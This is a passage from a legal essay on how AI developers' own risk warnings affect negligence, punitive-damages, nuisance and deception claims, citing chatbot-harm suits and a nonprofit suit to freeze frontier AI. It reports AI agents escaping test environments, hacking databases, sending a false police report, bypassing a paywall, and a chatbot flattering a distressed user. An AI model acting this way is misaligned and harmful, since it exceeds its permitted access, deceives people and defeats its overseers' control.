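A warning about biological weapons matches an AI-assisted biological attack much more closely. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI might soon supply the steps attackers were missing, and developers have since reported on particular models. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one model had reached that point, as Ramakrishnan notes. After that report, OpenAI would struggle to argue that an attack using that model was unforeseeable.

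The attacker's crime would not necessarily protect the company either. Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of proximate cause, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The victims would have more trouble with factual causation, because they would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded using other sources, such as textbooks or another company's model. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers, there might be no record of what the attacker asked the model.

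Warnings about loss of control have also come closer to describing real events. According to Ramakrishnan, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's online database. If a developer has warned that AI systems may escape human control, a break-in by an escaped system is a modest example of that danger, and a court could connect the two without describing the danger very broadly.

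But the company whose database was hacked might have no negligence claim even if the break-in was foreseeable. Negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage, and much less against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, leaving the company to pay for an investigation and better security. He writes that the developer would probably owe the company no duty under existing law to prevent that loss. He proposes that courts create one by borrowing from the federal law against computer hacking. Abungu's proposal would not help the company, because nobody suffered a personal injury.

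If the agent instead disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died, the death would be a kind of harm that negligence law covers, but the developer could argue that the chain of events from the agent's escape to a cancelled operation was too unexpected. A warning that mentioned attacks on hospitals or other essential services would then help the plaintiff far more than one about AI taking over the world.

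### The numbers a risk estimate leaves out

Even a warning that describes the exact harm that later occurred does not prove a breach. A company can foresee a danger and still take reasonable care, as a car manufacturer can with crashes. Courts often explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

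On this approach, a company should take a precaution if

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ is the probability of the accident without it, *P*₁ is the probability with it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Ramakrishnan uses invented figures for an AI developer to discuss bankruptcy, but they also work here. In his example, a disaster would cause $200 billion of damage, and its probability is 2% without a safety programme. The company can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive programme, each more expensive and more effective than the one before.

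| Safety programme | Total cost | Remaining probability | Extra cost of this step | Expected loss the step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme, for example, lowers the probability by 0.4 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion). The move costs only an extra $150 million, so a reasonable company would pay for it. If the company could then halve the remaining risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%, for another $300 million, it would prevent an expected loss of only $100 million. Under this test, it could decline without being negligent, even though it knew that some danger remained.

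Now suppose the company's chief executive had told an interviewer that the chance of disaster was 2%. A plaintiff might multiply 2% by $200 billion and argue that the company should have spent up to $4 billion on safety, but that would be right only if the spending removed the whole risk. The 2% forecast doesn't show how much any particular precaution would reduce the risk. If $50 million of extra testing lowered the probability from 2% to 1.9%, it would prevent an expected loss of $200 million, and the company should have paid for it. The company could refuse if the testing lowered the probability only to 1.999%, because the expected loss prevented would then be $2 million.

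Real estimates are even harder to use. To show that a particular release was careless, a plaintiff would need to know how much danger that release added. Amodei's 25% is an estimate for AI in general, with no defined loss or time limit. If Anthropic stopped releasing models, its competitors would continue, so the total risk might fall by much less than 25 percentage points.

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A good lawyer will still try to identify something specific that the company should have done. A public risk estimate seldom helps with that, but an internal email asking for three more weeks of testing helps a great deal because it identifies the precaution, indicates roughly how much delay it would have caused, and shows that someone who knew the product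 thought it was worthwhile.

### What the chatbot suits rely on

The families suing over chatbots have focused on evidence of this kind. Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. In a complaint filed that August, his family alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They also allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan finds similar allegations in several other suits, including one brought by Cedric Lacey and a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. First County Bank makes similar allegations in a suit over a man who killed his mother, and also alleges that Microsoft approved the launch knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

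These allegations are much more useful to a plaintiff than a prediction about extinction. They concern the model that the person used, and they identify a precaution that OpenAI could have taken. They also suggest that the main drawback of taking it would have been losing the advantage of launching before Google. If the families can prove these allegations, jurors won't need Altman's opinion about superhuman AI to decide whether the company was careless.

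OpenAI's defence may even make foreseeability easier to prove. In its answer to the Raine complaint, the company said it had done "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before releasing GPT-4o and that the model had passed. A company that tested for a danger can't easily claim it never considered that danger. The argument is therefore more likely to be about whether the testing was good enough and whether better testing would have saved Raine's life. OpenAI has also pointed to evidence that Raine was already mentally ill.

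The Raines would have to show that a longer evaluation would probably have found the problem and led OpenAI to delay or change the model. Weil argues that this will be difficult because nobody can trace how a model arrives at a harmful answer. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be more flexible. In some earlier cases, courts let juries infer that a company's carelessness caused an accident once plaintiffs had strong evidence that it increased the risk of that kind of accident. That inference would help the Raines only if they first proved that the shortened testing was careless.

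Allan Brooks's case involves a different kind of injury. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT persuaded Brooks over several weeks that he had broken modern cryptography and should alert government agencies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. OpenAI had already admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This admission is strong evidence that OpenAI knew the model could flatter people too much.

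Even so, OpenAI was writing about an update it had released late that month and withdrawn within days. The admission is more useful to Brooks, whose conversations took place in May, than to the Raine family, because Adam Raine died before the update came out. Brooks would still have to show that withdrawing the update was not enough.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related chatbot suits. For the suits against OpenAI, Ramakrishnan cites the complaints and the company's answer to Raine in an article that covers events up to late July 2026. The claims about shortened testing are still allegations.

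### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida makes much more use of Altman's public warnings. On 1 June 2026 its Attorney General sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally. The state alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and weakened users' ability to think. It brings its main claims under Florida's consumer-protection law instead of negligence, but they raise a similar question because the state can seek up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

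The Florida Attorney General first quotes Altman's 2015 blog post in paragraph 135, while describing how Altman recruited scientists to OpenAI. The quoted passage describes a machine that wipes people out because it doesn't care about them. Quoting it helps the state portray Altman as someone who understood the dangers of his own project, but the state does not tie the passage to any particular injury in Florida.

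The warnings become more important in paragraphs 157 and 158, under a heading that accuses OpenAI and Altman of knowing ChatGPT's dangers and ignoring them. The state quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, his fear of AI that designs pathogens or hacks computers, and his admission that he has guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. It then alleges that Altman can plan for his own safety but "cannot be bothered to consider the safety of people in Florida". This is effective rhetoric but weak evidence, because none of these statements concerns a chatbot encouraging suicide, and Altman's preparations for disaster do not show that he expected ChatGPT to harm teenagers.

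A sentence from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is more relevant. The company wrote that, when users give it unsafe requests, the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". That closely matches the allegation that ChatGPT advised people who were planning violence, and it is about one of the company's own products. OpenAI could hardly say that nobody had thought of the problem. It could respond, though, that the report goes on to describe extra training meant to reduce such answers, and that the people in these cases used later models.

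Like the families, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI replaced months of testing with one week. The state quotes an employee who said that staff planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". It also alleges that the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks admitted the process was "squeezed". Much of this comes from news articles, but the employees' testimony or internal documents, if the state obtained them, would probably damage OpenAI more than anything Altman said in 2015.

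The state also accuses OpenAI of overstating what ChatGPT can do. It quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", along with advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a farm and a tamale business. It calls the product "shockingly unreliable" and cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. A product can be both dangerous and unreliable, as when it gives bad medical advice. But the accusation of unreliability fits poorly with Altman's warnings about superhuman AI, which concern a machine that is far too capable.

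Florida also cites a reassurance from Altman as evidence against him. At a TED conference in April 2025, he said that developers learn to make AI safe by releasing it "while the stakes are relatively low". The state points out that Adam Raine died the same day. The remark suggests that Altman underestimated the danger, although his earlier warnings suggest that he understood it. Florida can use both if it argues that he worried about distant disasters and neglected immediate harm. It has yet to prove that case at trial.

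### When a warning helps the company

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI's frankness about errors helped it win. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

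A judge in Gwinnett County granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT could produce false information, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. Riehl had seen such errors before and soon found that ChatGPT's claim about Walters was false. The judge held that, in those circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

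OpenAI had foreseen such errors, since it had warned people about them. Walters argued that a careful company would not have released a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for operating ChatGPT at all, no matter how careful it was. Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently, and OpenAI had worked to reduce errors as well as warning people about them.

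The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it is in tension with Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a model can itself be careless. The difference in stakes explains some of that tension. The false answer did very little harm because its only reader quickly disbelieved it, so the benefits of releasing ChatGPT easily outweighed the harm. A judge might take a very different view of releasing a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

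The warning also worked because it reached Riehl, the person who read the false answer, and described the error he was about to encounter. Altman's comments about extinction would not have given Adam Raine comparable protection. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which would make it harder for the company to rely on warnings elsewhere. No warning to users can protect a stranger who is injured by what a user or an agent does, because the stranger had no chance to read it.

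## The argument that developers knowingly run an intolerable risk

The four nonprofits that sued five frontier developers in November 2026 accuse the companies of building their technology despite believing that it might kill everyone. This is a graver accusation than carelessness, which is what a negligence claim alleges. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the nonprofits allege that the companies created this danger "knowingly".

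A defendant's knowledge of a risk matters a great deal in some branches of the law and very little in others. It matters most when a plaintiff wants a jury to punish the defendant. The nonprofits instead want a judge to stop the work, which requires them to show that the danger is real.

### How the law treats a known danger

A jury that finds conscious disregard can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence (stronger proof than most civil claims require), and the conduct must be "despicable". In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the state's Supreme Court held that the defendant must have known the probable dangerous consequences of their conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show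 that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it.

Public warnings help meet the last requirement, because a chief executive's awareness satisfies it, but they help less with the others. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, and managers sold the car without inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A family suing over a chatbot would want similar test results showing the danger at issue in their case, since Sam Altman's public worries concern a different one.

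Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the harm it causes even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts consider whether the activity poses a serious risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and whether few people carry it on. A developer that admits nobody can reliably control very capable AI has nearly conceded the first point. The second depends on how the activity is defined, since millions of people use chatbots but only a few companies train frontier models. Gabriel Weil, who doubts that negligence law can handle AI, has proposed applying this doctrine to the most advanced systems. But the doctrine makes an activity more expensive without making it illegal, so it would help the victims of a disaster more than people trying to prevent one.

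Public nuisance law is better suited to prevention because a judge can order the person responsible to stop. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or a clear road. California's definition covers anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property and affects a considerable number of people at once. Public officials can ask for a court order on everyone's behalf, but a private plaintiff normally has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's.

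The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains. Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can treat a business's violation of almost any other law, civil or criminal, as unfair competition. Private plaintiffs can obtain a court order to stop the practice or the return of their money, but not damages, punitive or otherwise. The nonprofits would therefore gain nothing directly by proving that the companies' leaders behaved despicably, and need to show instead that the companies are breaking a law.

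### What the nonprofits ask for

Platkin LLP, the firm of former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, filed the case for Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
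- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Only the fourth resembles an existing crime, since both California and federal law prohibit breaking into computers. No statute forbids a company from building artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. This claim closely follows the state's definition of a public nuisance.

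The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, 12 November. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Neither order would withdraw a model already on sale. If the capability limit applied to each company separately, whichever company was ahead on the day of filing would stay ahead.

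The nonprofits quote the familiar statements by Altman, Amodei, Musk and Google DeepMind, and add a few others. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he preps "for survival". Musk said in 2023 that AI could cause "civilization destruction". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" among his concerns. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's S-1, amended two days before the suit, in which the company doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

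Alongside the quotations, Platkin LLP describes five recent incidents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The nonprofits cite news reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's systems allegedly sent Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. None of the five incidents involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, although the nonprofits say several of the companies have been investigating thousands of similar events.

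Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California gives defendants 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the companies' formal replies were not due before mid-December. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI in the same court on 16 November.

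### Why the warnings have to be true

Most plaintiffs who quote a defendant's warning only want to show what the defendant knew. They don't need the warning to be accurate, because the injury has already happened.

The nonprofits want to prevent a harm that hasn't happened, and a judge can't forbid an activity merely because the people doing it fear it. If Amodei sincerely believed that the next version of Claude would destroy the world, and was wrong, there would be nothing to prevent. The nonprofits therefore need the forecasts as evidence both of the danger and of what the companies knew. This is why, after describing the executives' fears, they write that the defendants "are not wrong" and add that science and independent experts support them.

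The incidents can't replace the forecasts as evidence, because they involve existing systems, which the nonprofits' proposed order would leave in use. To justify freezing the next generation, the nonprofits have to show that it will be much more dangerous than this one, which requires a prediction.

Relying on the warnings being true creates problems that the nonprofits would avoid by relying only on the fact that the warnings were made. Amodei's 25% is an admission only against Anthropic, so the nonprofits would need experts with their own estimates in a case against Google or Meta. They would also be asking a judge to believe the executives selectively, because they accept Amodei's 25% but not the 75% chance of a very good outcome that came with it.

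It is reasonable, up to a point, to believe a company's warnings more readily than its self-serving claims. People are usually more credible when they say something that hurts their own interests, and a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate how deadly its product is. Some critics think it does have a reason, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound worth investing in. The defendants can hardly make that argument themselves, since they would have to tell the judge that their own chief executives' warnings are unreliable. Their alternative is to argue that the warnings are sound and the companies may lawfully continue anyway.

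California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI avoids much of this difficulty. Bonta writes that coverage of the Hugging Face attack has "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, but that OpenAI simply used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He mentions that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade only to show that the company knew about the danger, because the attack itself proves that the danger was real.

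### Four premises

The nonprofits' case comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The developers assign high odds to catastrophe.
2. Those odds are credible.
3. Building more capable systems is therefore an unlawful risk.
4. A court can stop it, and should.

Each premise needs more support than the one before. A judge could accept the first two and still dismiss the case, and many people who worry about AI would probably do the same.

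### Whose odds, and odds of what?

Platkin LLP writes that the defendants assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Of the executives quoted in the paragraphs that follow, only Amodei gives a number, and it isn't limited to extinction. Zuckerberg lists concerns. Musk called the probability of "civilization destruction" "non-trivial" but allowed in the same sentence that people might regard it as small. When Altman talked about survival, he mentioned a lab-made virus and nuclear war as well as AI.

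Several of the statements are also old, and one sounds like a joke. OpenAI can argue that Altman's remarks in 2015 and 2016 describe a hypothetical machine, since OpenAI had no product then. It can add that many of the warnings described only what might happen if nobody acted to reduce the danger.

The nonprofits can answer the complaints about age and tone reasonably well. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, when OpenAI was selling ChatGPT, and nobody thinks the statement was a joke. Their answer to the complaint about missing numbers is weaker. They could say that nobody should risk everyone's life at any non-negligible odds, which many readers will find persuasive. But that is an argument that even low odds would be intolerable, and the nonprofits have alleged that the companies' odds are high.

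These estimates also cover AI in general, so they don't measure how much stopping one company would help. The nonprofits have partly dealt with this by suing five companies at once, so that no defendant can argue that stopping it would only let the other four take the lead. Companies outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could still continue. The order would therefore reduce the total risk by less than the estimates imply, and might increase it if the companies that took over were less careful.

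### Are the odds any good?

Amodei's 25%, like other executives' risk estimates, is a judgment about an event that has never happened, not a calculation like an engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will collapse. Informed people disagree enormously about these estimates. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems circumvent safety controls credible but considers the claims about existential threats speculative.

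The nonprofits describe frontier models as "black boxes" that the companies don't fully understand, and infer that the companies can't control them. Hetzscholdt also objects to this inference, arguing that nobody can predict aircraft, medicines or financial markets with complete certainty either, and societies permit them because people can monitor and limit the risks.

This is logically right, but the examples help the nonprofits. Aircraft makers and drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new product. In a passage that ABC News quotes, the nonprofits write that no other industry may treat making unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". They can also cite the California Attorney General, who says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

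OpenAI may have accidentally strengthened this part of the nonprofits' case. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that Bonta's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That objection is fair when a lawsuit has one defendant, but in a lawsuit with five it sounds like an admission that the whole industry has the problem.

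Evidence of lost control supports the conclusion that current systems sometimes do harmful things their developers didn't intend, and that developers sometimes notice late. The 25% figure is still a guess, though. Getting from this evidence to human extinction requires assumptions about how quickly AI will improve and whether safeguards will improve with it. The nonprofits would need experts to defend each of those assumptions.

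### Why would a dangerous activity be an unlawful one?

Even a very dangerous activity is lawful unless some law forbids it. The nonprofits can rely on existing computer-crime laws when the activity is hacking other people's computers. But those laws generally punish people who break in knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI might also dispute the word "deploying", since the agents were running on experimental models it had not released.

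For artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement, the argument has to rest almost entirely on public nuisance. A judge would have to find that research that has so far injured nobody unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. Whether an interference is unreasonable depends partly on how useful the activity is, so the companies could use their optimistic capability forecasts to argue that AI will benefit medicine and the economy. The nonprofits could reply that the companies can pursue many of those benefits with their existing models, which the order wouldn't restrict.

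The companies would most likely reply to the charge of knowing wrongdoing that they issue warnings because they are trying to reduce the risk. Anthropic has long justified its existence by arguing that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it should be somebody who takes the danger seriously. The signatories of the extinction statement could add that they asked the world to treat the problem as a priority, which people indifferent to it would be unlikely to do.

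This reply is strong against a demand for punitive damages, because someone who spends heavily on precautions and asks governments for help isn't obviously disregarding anybody's safety. A jury might think otherwise if the company had also rushed a particular launch. The reply is much weaker against a nuisance claim. A factory that poisons a river is a nuisance even if its owner is sincerely working on a filter, though the owner's good intentions might persuade a judge to allow more time.

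The nonprofits also dispute the facts behind the reply. They allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that executives have continued development while acknowledging that they "cannot reliably control" the technology, according to EconoTimes. The companies could respond most effectively by showing that their testing and monitoring keep the next generation of models within acceptable limits, which would make the warnings matter much less. To do so, they would also have to describe how those safeguards failed in July.

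### Can a judge stop it in advance?

Courts sometimes ban an activity because of harm that may never occur, though they are reluctant to. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical-waste landfill and required the owner to dig up the waste, even though nothing had leaked. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a court should require less certainty when the possible harm is more severe.

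Ryan's principle is about as favorable to the nonprofits as they could hope for. Suppose a judge thought Amodei's estimate was a hundred times too high and put the chance of human extinction at 0.25%. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would still be 20 million lives. It is hard to imagine a court letting a landfill with that risk stay open.

The same arithmetic, however, could justify banning almost anything that somebody says has a small chance of causing extinction. It could also justify hurrying, if AI had a small chance of preventing some other disaster. Wilsonville's experts explained how the landfill would cause harm. It sat above an abandoned coal mine, and the ground was likely to sink. A percentage from an interview doesn't show how a more capable model would escape, what it would then be able to attack or why existing defences would fail. The nonprofits would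 have a stronger case if they explained these things as concretely as Wilsonville's experts did.

The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. That explains why the complaint, as reported by EconoTimes, says the Irreplaceable Education Fund moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

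This may well be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because the group's staff had spent time responding to a policy that threatened the group's mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The companies could answer that the doctors were dealing with a policy already in force, while the nonprofits have chosen to campaign against a possible future. The Alliance for Secure AI would have particular difficulty overcoming this objection, since it exists to work on AI risk. The other nonprofits need only show that they diverted time from other work to deal with AI.

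If the nonprofits get past this, the companies will argue that courts are the wrong body to decide. A judge hearing one case has no staff of AI researchers, can't negotiate with China and can't easily revise a rule every few months. California judges may also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when that would require them to set complicated economic policy. Ramakrishnan argues that governing AI through liability lawsuits has limits that neither judges nor legislators could remove by changing the liability rules. He is writing about damages, but an order freezing an industry would require much more of a court than a damages award does.

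Such an order would be hard even to write, because a company needs to know whether it is complying and "more capable" has no agreed meaning. A new model might be better at chemistry than the old one but worse at hacking. A software update might make an old model more useful without any new training. Each dispute would go back to the judge, who would in effect regulate five of the world's largest AI developers.

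The nonprofits answer that nobody else is regulating the technology. They write that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products", as quoted by Claims Journal. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or penalties. Congress has not regulated the technology, but the Democrats who won control of Congress in November want to, and a cautious judge might see that as a reason to wait.

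Courts do stop nuisances without waiting for new legislation, and a problem's size doesn't by itself prevent them from acting. But the nonprofits have made their task harder by requesting such a broad order. A judge convinced by every alarming quotation could still think a halt by five companies was too blunt, and prefer to require better test environments or outside inspections. Hetzscholdt takes much the same view, calling the evidence of safety problems substantial and the case for this particular injunction considerably more difficult.

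### The earlier suit in Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara who lives in Hawaii, had already tried a narrower version in 2025. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt describes asking a federal court to keep OpenAI from deploying its products in Hawaii until the company could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. The suit alleged defective products, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance.

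Hunt used OpenAI's words differently from the nonprofits. The article quotes Altman's line about the end of the world, concedes that he was "probably joking", and then turns to the extinction statement he signed eight years later, in 2023. That statement proves awareness of the danger. To say what the company should do about it, Hunt used OpenAI's safety commitments, including its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. An order based on a company's promises is easier to write than one based on its fears, because the promises describe what the company has to do.

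OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The argument is rather too broad. Federal judges leave some matters to the elected branches, particularly in foreign affairs, but they regularly decide nuisance and product liability cases, including cases on subjects that Congress could regulate.

Standing was a more serious obstacle. A federal plaintiff has to show a concrete personal injury that has happened or is imminent, and Hunt's article mostly describes dangers to Hawaii as a whole, such as the disruption of professional jobs within five to seven years. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't establish standing by spending money on the problem it is suing over. California's highest court had accepted a version of that argument in 2023, which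 gives the nonprofits a good reason to sue in state court.

Hunt did not get the pause, and ChatGPT remained available in Hawaii. Hunt's request was still closer than the nonprofits' freeze to what states have since sought, because most of the states would let development continue under certain conditions.

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Order sought |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 2025 | OpenAI | No products in Hawaii until OpenAI adopts safety measures it has endorsed |
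| Florida, motion of September 2026 | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | Five developers | No systems more capable than those of the filing date, and no autonomous AI research into building them |
| California, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | An end to the alleged unlawful practices and the alleged nuisance |

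The eight states' order could amount to a ban on self-improving models, because nobody currently knows how to ensure that such a model shares human values. OpenAI could meet Florida's condition, however. After Florida asked for its order, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI can argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Florida can reply that a company able to pause voluntarily could also obey a judge, and that without an order OpenAI alone would decide when the safeguards were good enough.

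## When a public forecast misleads consumers, regulators or investors

Someone who sues for deception claims that a company told the public one thing while knowing or believing another. This differs from the argument of the nonprofits that want to freeze AI development, which depends on the developers' warnings being true. Both reassuring and exciting forecasts can be deceptive. Separate laws cover deception of consumers, regulators and investors, so a statement that is harmless under one law can be very expensive under another.

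### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceiving consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead a reasonable person about a material fact, meaning one likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. A private plaintiff who sues for fraud has to prove more, including that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the plaintiff relied on it and suffered a loss.

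Companies have no general duty to publish everything they know. An omission usually becomes deceptive when it turns something the company did say into a half-truth. For example, if a developer advertises that its chatbot passed a safety review, a customer would want to know that the review was supposed to take three months but lasted a week.

Forecasts also raise the question of when an uncertain event is material. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court said that materiality to investors depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A 2% chance of something that would wipe out a $500 billion company is an expected loss of $10 billion, which most shareholders would want to know about. The same 2% chance might be immaterial to a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager. The parent would care much more about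 how the chatbot responds to a user in distress.

### When a prediction can be false

A failed forecast shows only that the speaker was mistaken. To prove deception, a plaintiff has to show that when the speaker made the forecast, they didn't believe it or had no proper basis for it.

The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it also described how an opinion can still break the law.

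A forecast or other opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it. It can also contain a false statement of fact. If a chief executive says "we expect to reach this milestone in 2027 because our latest model passed every test", the claim about the tests is a statement of fact, and the word "expect" doesn't protect it. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

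The Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer objects, the company may give its opinion without mentioning the objection. A developer could likewise argue that it did not have to disclose one researcher's pessimism, but that argument would be weaker if the researcher led the team that made the forecast.

Whether a forecast misleads also depends on where and how it is made. The Court observed that investors don't expect baseless, off-the-cuff judgments in a formal filing. They may well expect some at a conference. Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" was an unprepared answer to a question whose wording he disliked, and listeners had little reason to assume that Anthropic's staff had calculated it. If the same number appeared in a prospectus, the document a company gives potential buyers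 of its shares, readers would have reason to think someone had calculated it.

*Omnicare* also helps in assessing Anthropic's forecast about powerful AI, which went from "could" in the letter to the White House to "we expect" on the website. The change doesn't prove deception, though it looks bad, because the company may sincerely have held the more confident view. A plaintiff would need internal documents showing that the company didn't hold that view or had almost no basis for it.

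In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court interpreted one section of a securities statute. Federal courts have since applied that decision to other securities claims, but a judge hearing a consumer case under state law doesn't have to follow it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

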